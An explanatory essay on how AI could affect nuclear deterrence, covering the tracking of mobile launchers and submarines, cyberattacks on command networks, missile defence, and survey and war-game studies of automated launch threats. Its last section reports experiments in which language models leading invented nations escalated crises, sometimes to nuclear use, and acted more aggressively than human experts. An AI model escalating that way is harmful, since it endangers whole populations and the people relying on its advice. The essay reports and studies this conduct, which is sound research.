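A *road-mobile launcher* is a truck that carries and fires a missile and survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China have them, and the United States does not. Suppose a satellite photographs one on a road, and the truck then drives off at 40 km/h. The longer it takes for another satellite to pass, the harder the truck is to find again.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that 21 small satellites run by the American company Planet could photograph a given place about six times a day, and that Planet planned to raise this to as many as thirty. With six passes a day, a missile truck travelling at 40 km/h has four hours to move between photographs. It can go 160 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 80,000 km², nearly the size of Austria. With thirty passes it has 48 minutes,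 and the circle shrinks to about 3,200 km². Five times as many passes make the area 25 times smaller because the area grows with the square of the time between passes. A larger network than Planet's in 2024 could pass more often, and with a pass every ten minutes the circle would be about 140 km².

The search is easier if the truck has to stay on a single road, because 48 minutes of driving leaves only 64 km of road to check. Planet's satellites take ordinary photographs, which need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Over land, the two coincide for only about 30 per cent of the hours in a year. A launcher that left at dusk and drove for ten hours could be anywhere in 500,000 km², an area the size of Spain.

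Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, but they used to be very expensive. Based on figures from a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study, watching a given area three-quarters of the time would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. However, a small satellite can image only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, so the cost of covering a whole country has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

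Someone then has to find the launcher in the images. AI is well suited to this because American sensors probably already collect more than human analysts can look at. In 2019 Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that there were too few pictures of launchers to train a reliable program. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that spies, drones and other sensors would add to the data, and that analysts could check the program's answers. Winter-Levy also points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing. Kallenborn's argument is stronger, because a program is useful even if it only narrows the search.

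The rarity of launchers is a harder problem to solve. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a program that mistook one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could report about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

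That test took place by 2021, and AI has improved a great deal since. Fetter and Sankaran's suggestion that rising computing costs would slow its progress has not held up. But a better program can still fail in conditions its makers never tested, and the owner of the launchers has a strong incentive to create such conditions.

Many ways of hiding a launcher are cheap. Crews can hang netting over roads, park in tunnels or under bridges, build decoys, drive faster and move at night. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would have looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, and the country had hundreds of thousands of those. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites, though this would be provocative.

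MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, modelled a search that combined several kinds of sensor and found that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect mobile missiles today. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation notes that regular gaps in coverage of tens of minutes would let launchers repeatedly move tens of kilometres unseen. Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, was less confident that China's DF-31 launchers would survive. Although Li doubted that a proposed American radar network could track them persistently, Li did not think their survival was guaranteed, because the American arsenal is so large.

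### Hitting it in time

A mobile launcher can move away after it is found, because an intercontinental missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In half an hour a truck can drive 20 km, so even an attacker who knew its exact position when the missile was fired would have to cover about 1,250 km². More frequent satellite passes can't reduce that area unless the missile can receive new directions in flight. The United States has avoided building this capability into its nuclear missiles for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal.

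The alternative is to bombard the whole area. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could use many roads or drive off them. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would require 3,600 warheads, more than twice the number that New START allowed either side to deploy.

AI could help more here by guiding drones that wait near a launcher's hiding place and attack as soon as the launcher appears. Ukraine's drones destroyed Russian bombers in 2025, but those bombers were parked at airfields. Drones searching for moving launchers deep inside Russia or China would have to get past air defences, and American versions were still at an early experimental stage in 2024.

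Many launchers spend peacetime in garrisons that satellites can easily see. An attacker wouldn't need AI to find them there, so the protection described above applies only once they leave.

### Finding a submarine

Radar can't find a submerged submarine directly because seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves within a very short distance. Low-frequency sound travels much further, but the ocean distorts it, and shipping is increasing the background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

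AI might add *sensor fusion*, which means combining weak evidence from many sources. A faint sound might mean nothing by itself, but it would be stronger evidence of a submarine if a nearby detector also registered the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull. Software could combine such readings with satellite images of wakes, reports from underwater drones and intercepted communications.

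*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) explains why more processing doesn't necessarily make submarines easier to find. A detector sensitive enough to pick up very faint signals also picks up noise. A search involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a signal is real, and submarines are rare, so false alarms can overwhelm the real detections. Tracking software may then join false alarms into a convincing path for a submarine that doesn't exist. Theoretical work shows that if false alarms become dense enough, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI that only analysed the same data better would eventually reach this limit.

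Stefanick also calculated how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines hiding in 3 million km² of sea. The calculation assumes that the American crews know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 km, never have a false alarm, and meet no resistance. If the targets stood still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved, the Americans would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine, and even then the chance of having found all five would be only about 77 per cent. If AI doubled the detection range, the search would still take three months.

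American submarines are harder to find because they can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. An underwater drone following a submarine would soon run out of energy, so others would have to take over. If the drones could signal to each other over 10 km, covering 10 million km² would take about 100,000 of them. A drone with an advanced power system might travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, following a submarine for about twelve days. A nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but a reactor-powered drone quiet enough to be useful would cost nearly as much as a submarine.

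Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes finding missile submarines with satellites and following them with drones. Some satellites would use radar to look for surface wakes, and others would use laser light, which at some frequencies can reach a submarine 200 metres down in clear weather. But missile submarines normally patrol deep and slowly, which makes their wakes hard to detect. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a shallow, fast submarine produces surface waves of 10 to 20 cm, while one moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces none that a sensor could detect. Lasers do not depend on wakes, but bad weather would limit them, and a crew could respond by going deeper.

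Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, agrees. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, only AI applied to passive sonar (which listens without sending out sound) improved detection, and only gradually. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, however, argue in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding submarines may become impossible by the 2050s. These forecasts are partly compatible, because Stefanick's 20 years end in 2045. But a navy that orders a submarine now will expect it to serve into the 2050s.

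History gives some reason for caution about the optimistic forecasts. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became much better at following Soviet submarines than most people realised. The Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Stefanick quotes David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet Union responded by keeping its missile submarines in protected waters near home and making them quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage.

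New sensors may even help the side that is hiding. China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space. Graham and Singer describe it as a threat to American submarines in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. In *China’s Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's undersea expansion was arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Near the Chinese coast, the network could find the American attack submarines that threaten China's missile submarines. Extending it across the Pacific to look for American missile submarines would be much harder.

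### Why an attack has to be nearly perfect

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each. Submarines leave even less room for error, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

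Real failures would not be independent. If the recognition software can't detect launchers under a new kind of netting, it may miss dozens at once. In an extreme case, the system might have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none, which would leave all of them able to retaliate. On average five launchers would still survive, but the chance of a perfect attack would be 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

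A large force is therefore less safe than first calculated if all of it hides in the same way. Keeping some missiles on trucks and others on submarines helps, because a discovery that exposes the trucks probably won't expose the submarines.

The attacker would also have trouble estimating its chances of success, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably ask how the claim had been verified.

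Missile silos don't move, so destroying them is mainly a matter of accuracy. Pimpale cites a 2017 finding by Lieber and Press that modern missiles are much more precise than Cold War missiles and could become precise to within metres. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a tenfold gain in accuracy would let an attacker use a warhead a thousand times smaller. An attack on American silos that might kill one to seven million people with today's warheads might then kill 10,000 to 40,000.

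Pimpale argues that the *nuclear taboo*, the norm that nuclear weapons must not be used, would no longer hold back a disarming strike that killed so few people. But Fetter and Sankaran's low figure applies only to strikes on silos. They expect that destroying bomber bases and buried command posts would still require large warheads, and that an attack on all of a country's nuclear forces would still kill several million people.

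### Disabling the order to retaliate

A state that launches on warning could empty its silos before an attack arrived, so an attacker would want to prevent or delay the launch order. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, could help the attacker do this because ground radars detect them late. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these vehicles could leave an American president about 2 minutes to decide after radar had confirmed an attack, compared with 14 minutes for an ordinary missile. The United States could avoid losing most of that time by accepting confirmation from a second set of satellites.

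Destroying a whole command network would be much harder. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI might help to find mobile command posts, but it wouldn't make these bunkers easier to destroy. Large groups of small satellites are also making communications harder to cut. With 30,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be high in the sky over any point on Earth.

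Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and the hardest for outsiders to assess. In the 1990s the US Defense Department found an electronic back door through which an intruder could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. Israel reportedly blinded Syrian air defences by hacking them before it bombed a reactor in 2007. Russian hackers disabled satellite modems in Ukraine just before the 2022 invasion, but Ukraine was still able to defend itself. Fetter and Sankaran note that later attacks on satellite systems in that war were cruder, and suggest that sophisticated attacks may work only once, against an opponent who isn't expecting them.

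AI has since become very good at finding software flaws. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example but still thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. A more realistic aim would be to confuse its operators or slow them down. The owners of command networks can use the same AI to find and repair flaws first. An attacker must also stay inside the network undetected, and can test its software only on a model of the secret system.

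Even a successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. A cyberattack might still give an attacker extra minutes to find launchers and submarines, so it is more useful as part of a larger attack than on its own.

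### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence would make the other routes easier, because the attacker would no longer have to destroy every launcher. Suppose again that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that each launcher carries one missile. If defences then stopped 90 per cent of the surviving missiles, the chance that none got through would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 61 per cent.

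A missile is easiest to hit in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when its engines are burning and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. To reach a missile launched from deep inside Russia or China in time, interceptors would probably have to be in orbit already. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place. An interceptor that can reach targets up to 500 km away covers about 1/650 of the Earth's surface at any moment, so it would take about 650 evenly spread interceptors to have one within reach on average, and more to be confident of a hit.

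The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. A missile that burns out sooner would require many more. The number also grows with the number of missiles launched together from the same area. One Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, so stopping all of them would take more than 25,000 interceptors even if each missile took as long to burn out as the Hwasong-18. One surviving submarine might therefore defeat the tens of thousands of orbital interceptors that Pimpale proposes.

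Defences that work later, while warheads are coasting through space, need fewer interceptors but have to tell warheads from decoys. AI could help by comparing data from several sensors, but it would need examples of the decoys to learn from, and a rival can hide these or stage misleading tests. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* uses recent interceptions in combat to question whether countries such as Iran and North Korea can easily build good decoys. Russia and China have already deployed theirs and are also developing glide vehicles, which fly too low for the interceptors that defend US territory. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, would avoid missile defences altogether.

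Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan for a national missile defence that includes interceptors in space. The administration estimated that it would take three years to build, an estimate the essay calls generous. In June 2026 Pimpale listed it among the systems the United States was still pursuing. According to Winter-Levy, it could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

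### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s?

Pimpale argues that AI could bring a much larger change, because disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI that can do most engineering and administrative work might make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than its rival could respond.

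Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this spending is for mental work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing and operating the rockets. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production and operating costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

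Some reduction in price is possible. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. One can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because makers have to recover the cost of design and testing from few sales. Large orders would lower the price. A tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s is therefore conceivable, but these accounts don't show that it is likely.

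Even this reduction might not be enough for missile defence. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. Making the interceptor ten times cheaper would only make the two prices equal. Pimpale's example of a successful defence uses a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundred times cheaper. If it takes 1,600 orbiting interceptors to stop one missile, they would cost $160 million even at that price.

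Mobile launchers may be more exposed than this comparison suggests. Radar satellites and recognition software don't have to destroy anything, so cheaper engineering would improve them more directly. But the defender's countermeasures are also cheap. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple to deploy hundreds of false radio transmitters for every real one. Netting and tunnels don't require advanced AI either.

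How quickly a new capability could appear matters as well as its cost. The first satellite of an American radar network that Pimpale cites is due for launch in 2028. Rivals can watch satellites go up and respond by building more missiles, hiding them better or trying to sabotage the project. By contrast, a government could secretly use a new AI model on data from satellites it already has. The most likely surprise is therefore a sudden improvement in analysis, which would be limited by what existing sensors can detect.

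*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* forecasts much faster AI progress than most nuclear specialists do, but still assigns a low probability to a strike that destroys all of a major rival's weapons. According to the paper, China could probably protect its deterrent because it has its own AI industry, while Russia might eventually fail to keep up. Assessing the danger country by country seems better than giving a single date, since countermeasures work only if a country can build them before the attacker learns to defeat them. Published estimates for the next decade give submarines the best prospects of surviving. The prospects are worse for mobile launchers, especially those of a country with few roads, few missiles and no help from a stronger ally.

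### Why suspicion is enough to cause trouble

A disarming strike makes sense only if the attacker is nearly certain it will succeed, but a defender has reason to worry at much lower odds. A government that saw a one in ten chance that its rival had found all its launchers could not safely ignore it. Even if mistaken, this belief would make the government more willing to strike first.

Kallenborn points out that neither side in a crisis would know how much the other could find, so sending bombers away to protect them could look like preparation for a strike. Better surveillance can make this worse even if it can't follow launchers on the road. Fetter and Sankaran note that satellites could show crews getting ready to leave their garrisons, giving an attacker a last chance to strike before the launchers disperse. A country that knows this might send its launchers out at the first sign of trouble.

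A state could also exploit the fear by bluffing. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that it might disable one part of a rival's defences with a cyberattack and claim that it could do the same to the rival's nuclear weapons. Reassuring a rival is much harder, because a government can't easily prove that it is unable to find the rival's submarines, and showing what its sensors can do would teach the rival how to avoid them.

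The safest responses to such fears, such as tunnels, quieter submarines and spare communication links, take years to build. But a government that already has warning satellites can adopt launch on warning almost immediately, or give local commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with the capital. A sudden scare about what AI can find, even a mistaken one, could therefore push a government towards the measures most likely to start a war by accident.

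## Survey experiments and war games with human players

A government's reaction to a scare about its hidden launchers depends on the people who make the decisions. Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on presidents during a nuclear crisis, so they study how other people behave in hypothetical ones.

In a *survey experiment*, respondents read a short account of a crisis and say what they would support. Researchers randomly assign respondents to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a strike would use nuclear or conventional weapons. With a few hundred people in each group, the groups should be similar in age, politics and temperament, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from that detail.

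In a *war game*, officials, officers and other experts play the members of a government and agree on a response to a crisis, often over several hours. Researchers can also assign teams to different versions of the scenario at random, but each team produces only one decision. A game with 500 players in teams of five therefore yields 100 decisions.

### Would the public support nuclear use?

People who hold the nuclear taboo should reject nuclear weapons even when using them would be advantageous. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this by asking Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90,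 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the scenario.

About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it was as effective as the conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. People who found nuclear weapons unthinkable would have cared little about the odds of success, and Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using them.

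Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), gave nearly 800 Americans a choice like the one President Harry Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can fight on and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred one that would kill two million. When conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 people, support was about 67 per cent. This 11-point gap between conventional and nuclear bombing is the study's best measure of aversion to the weapon itself.

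In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's Ayatollah stay on as a spiritual leader, and more than 40 per cent still chose the bomb. A commentary in War on the Rocks attributes this to a desire for revenge, and notes that the result might differ for another enemy because nine in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of Iran in 2013. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on experiments since 2019 that used variations of the Iran story and examined the influence of political identity, gender and the wish to punish. It found that people have no common approach to nuclear weapons, and warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid using them.

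Neither al-Qaeda nor Iran could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The surveys are therefore a clean test of the taboo, because fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain why respondents held back. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to confrontations between nuclear powers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that invented scenarios leave out real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons.

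The surveys refute the idea that American voters would reliably stop a president from using nuclear weapons against a weaker enemy. The taboo may still have force, since it may work mainly on officials, or through fear of the reaction abroad. Schwartz (2024) quotes an old American assessment that the American public would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while many more people in Western Europe would doubt that it was just.

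### Can a machine make a nuclear threat believable?

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that a leader could make a suicidal nuclear threat more believable by giving the decision to a computer. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car forces the other driver to swerve. Giving launch authority to local commanders is a weaker commitment, because a commander can still refuse. A computer will follow its program even if the result is a catastrophe for the country that built it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was only partly automatic and left the last step to an officer.

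Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument in Britain in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, he has announced that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

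Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, which measures how credible the threat is. They also said whether Britain should join the attack anyway, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO held back. Because a real system might have an override, the second survey omitted a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The members of Parliament (MPs) also got this milder wording. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each read both versions in random order.

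| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No clear change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of mistaken use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

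In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the threat when it was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin controlled it. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to cause a backlash, with more people seeing Russia as a danger and wanting higher military spending, but neither view changed significantly.

Mentioning nuclear weapons affected respondents more than automating them did. An earlier version of the paper by Schwartz and Horowitz includes a vague warning from Putin that made no nuclear threat. After reading this warning, 35 per cent of the public thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO attacked, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, the explicit threat raised opposition to the attack by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added another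 0.18.

The results for MPs don't fit the theory well. Automation is supposed to deter by making the threat more believable, but MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. They were still less willing to attack when the threat was automated, a difference equivalent to about ten of the 117 changing their minds. In the brinkmanship models, a threat that leaves the probability of war unchanged shouldn't change anyone's decision. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. The experiment tested neither explanation, and the difference could also be partly due to chance.

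A threat gives NATO a reason to hold back only if holding back is safer than attacking. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of an accident by about 12 points if NATO attacked and by about 13 if it didn't. If a respondent had put the two risks at 50 and 25 per cent with Putin in control, automation would raise them to 62 and 38 per cent, so obeying Putin would reduce the danger by 24 points instead of 25. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident might still encourage the target to give in. That makes sense if giving in would end the crisis and get the system switched off. If the system would stay on, automation increases the danger without giving NATO more reason to obey.

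### The August 2026 restatement and the objections

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) restated the argument for a wider audience in August, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They think most leaders would not automate a launch, but that some might be tempted if they feared a strike on the capital, expected AI to speed up a conventional war so much that defeat would come within days, or were already losing. They describe the changes in opinion, now given as 9 to 13 points, as meaningful but modest.

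Schwartz and Horowitz also discuss the most serious objection to automated threats, that the other side may not believe the machine exists. Leaders rarely like to give up control, and a state won't publish the program's code in case an enemy finds a weakness in it. If automated threats work, every state also has a reason to claim falsely that it has built such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a reasonable chance that the system is real might be enough to deter an opponent, and they think their survey results suggest this.

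The surveys can't support that claim, because every respondent read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Researchers would have to vary how sure the agencies were to test it. The second survey offers weak evidence that doubt matters, since automation had no clear effect on the public's willingness to attack once the text no longer ruled out an override.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a more general case against automated launch. An opponent could try to manipulate the data the system receives, and the system would have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from. These are good reasons for a government not to build such a system, but they are less reassuring to its opponents, because a system built anyway might misread an ordinary air patrol.

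The evidence shows that automation can make a threat somewhat more frightening under favourable conditions, but whether it would give a real government more bargaining power is still unknown. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO use war games to work out in advance how it would respond to such a threat.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

The largest experimental war game on nuclear command is the International Crisis Wargame, which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution ran with two colleagues at the Naval War College. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams, who played in the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina, and online. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, though only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise.

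Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers randomly assigned teams to be told that they had a cyber weapon that could probably cut the neighbour's ability to launch, that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them, both, or neither.

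Many strategists would expect the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous. That isn't what happened:

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second represent only about nine teams, all of which had the cyber weapon. If nuclear use were unrelated to having the cyber weapon, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the teams that had it would be about one in 500. The other differences could be due to chance, because the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is about three teams and the gap in alerts is about seven.

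The model of the first-strike threshold explains part of this result. A weapon that stops the other side from launching reduces the retaliation expected after a first strike, and teams that had it became more aggressive. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included a cyberattack on its nuclear command. More than 30 per cent of teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

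The model also implies that vulnerability makes a state quicker to strike, but this prediction failed. Vulnerable teams mostly said the threat made them more cautious, and some players doubted their own weapons would work. No team's written plan cited fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

But many teams responded to it in ways that could cause an accident, by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or proposing to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command network. Under that order, a software failure that looked like sabotage could have started a nuclear war. These teams wanted their neighbour to know about such orders, so they had independently devised something close to Schwartz and Horowitz's automated threat.

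Players also trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the enemy's, although the briefing described both in nearly the same words. This bears on whether leaders would trust AI meant to locate hidden launchers. Lalwani expected a president to ask how anyone had verified the AI's findings, but many of these players didn't seem to ask the equivalent question about their cyber weapon. They had less reason to ask than a president would, however, because people in a game usually accept the briefing.

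Nuclear attacks were rare even in the second scenario, where 9 per cent of teams launched one. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the taboo is still strong. One player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for pushing to use the arsenal. But the neighbour could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and fear of that would have produced the same restraint. The surveys, in which the enemy couldn't retaliate, found much less restraint.

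### Games about AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 experts in 48 teams advised an American president. Language models also played the same game. An American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the teams set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams learned that the weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and its crew's training also varied. In the next move, the president uses the weapon against the boats, but it misfires and kills Chinese crew members. China then either escalates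 or tries to preserve the status quo.

China's behaviour changed what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This suggests that players pay more attention to what an opponent does than to the quality of the machines. The result is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, because each side of the comparison had only about 24 teams. If half of one group chose an action, about 80 per cent of the other would have had to choose it for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

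Experts are more worried about AI than these games suggest. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 specialists in which a large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The two findings are compatible, because inadvertent escalation comes from errors and misreadings that a short game with a fixed script may never produce.

### From imaginary crises to real ones

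Random assignment can show that a detail changed people's answers, but it can't make them feel the danger. The average MP leaned towards attacking Russian forces in every version of the Estonia scenario, despite putting the chance of a nuclear response at well over a third. Some of those who favoured an attack may also have done so in a real crisis, but others might not have, and the survey can't show which.

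Members of the public don't order nuclear strikes, though they may influence those who do. In experiments, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. A review of 162 paired experiments, cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, found that more than 98 per cent of effects had the same direction among elites and the public. But other studies have found fairly large gaps between the two groups in basic support for nuclear use, and the MPs in the Estonia study differed from the public on both credibility and accidents. Public surveys are a safer guide to which details matter than to how many leaders would fire.

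Games come closer to how cabinets work, because players have to persuade each other. In Schneider's cyber game, however, nobody played the neighbour. This made the teams' results comparable, but *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that it muted the consequences of the players' choices. A team that attacked the neighbour's missile bases never found out whether any had survived.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the cyber weapon was also unrealistically powerful. They chose it so that a failure to find any effect would be convincing. The weapon's power strengthens their result about vulnerability, since even an extreme threat didn't cause a nuclear attack, but it weakens their result about overconfidence, because real commanders would probably have a less reliable weapon and might trust it less.

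How reliably a cyberattack could disable nuclear command depends on the network. In the later article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that a command system with a few large hubs gives an attacker more confidence that a cyberattack will disable it, and so more reason to escalate deliberately. Extra pathways reduce that confidence, but the added complexity makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely, especially where nuclear and conventional networks overlap. Schneider considers attacks that exploit operators' trust in their data the most dangerous. The cyber weapon in the 2023 game only cut off the ability to launch, so no team had to decide what to do when its own data might be false.

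## Experiments with language models playing nuclear crises

Unlike a team of experts, a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times in a day, while the researcher changes one detail at a time. Since 2024, researchers have used such games to study how models behave when they lead a country in a crisis or advise its leader. The results have made alarming headlines, but a model that launches missiles in a game might not advise a real government to do so, and the government might ignore the advice.

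An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. The models chose actions from a list, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with twelve newer models.

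Lamparth and colleagues gave models the same Taiwan Strait game that 214 experts had played. The game had no nuclear options. The models agreed with the experts on many points but were sometimes more aggressive. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which makes the models poor substitutes for a particular group of people.

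### Payne's tournament

The most detailed experiment so far is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games in different scenarios, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

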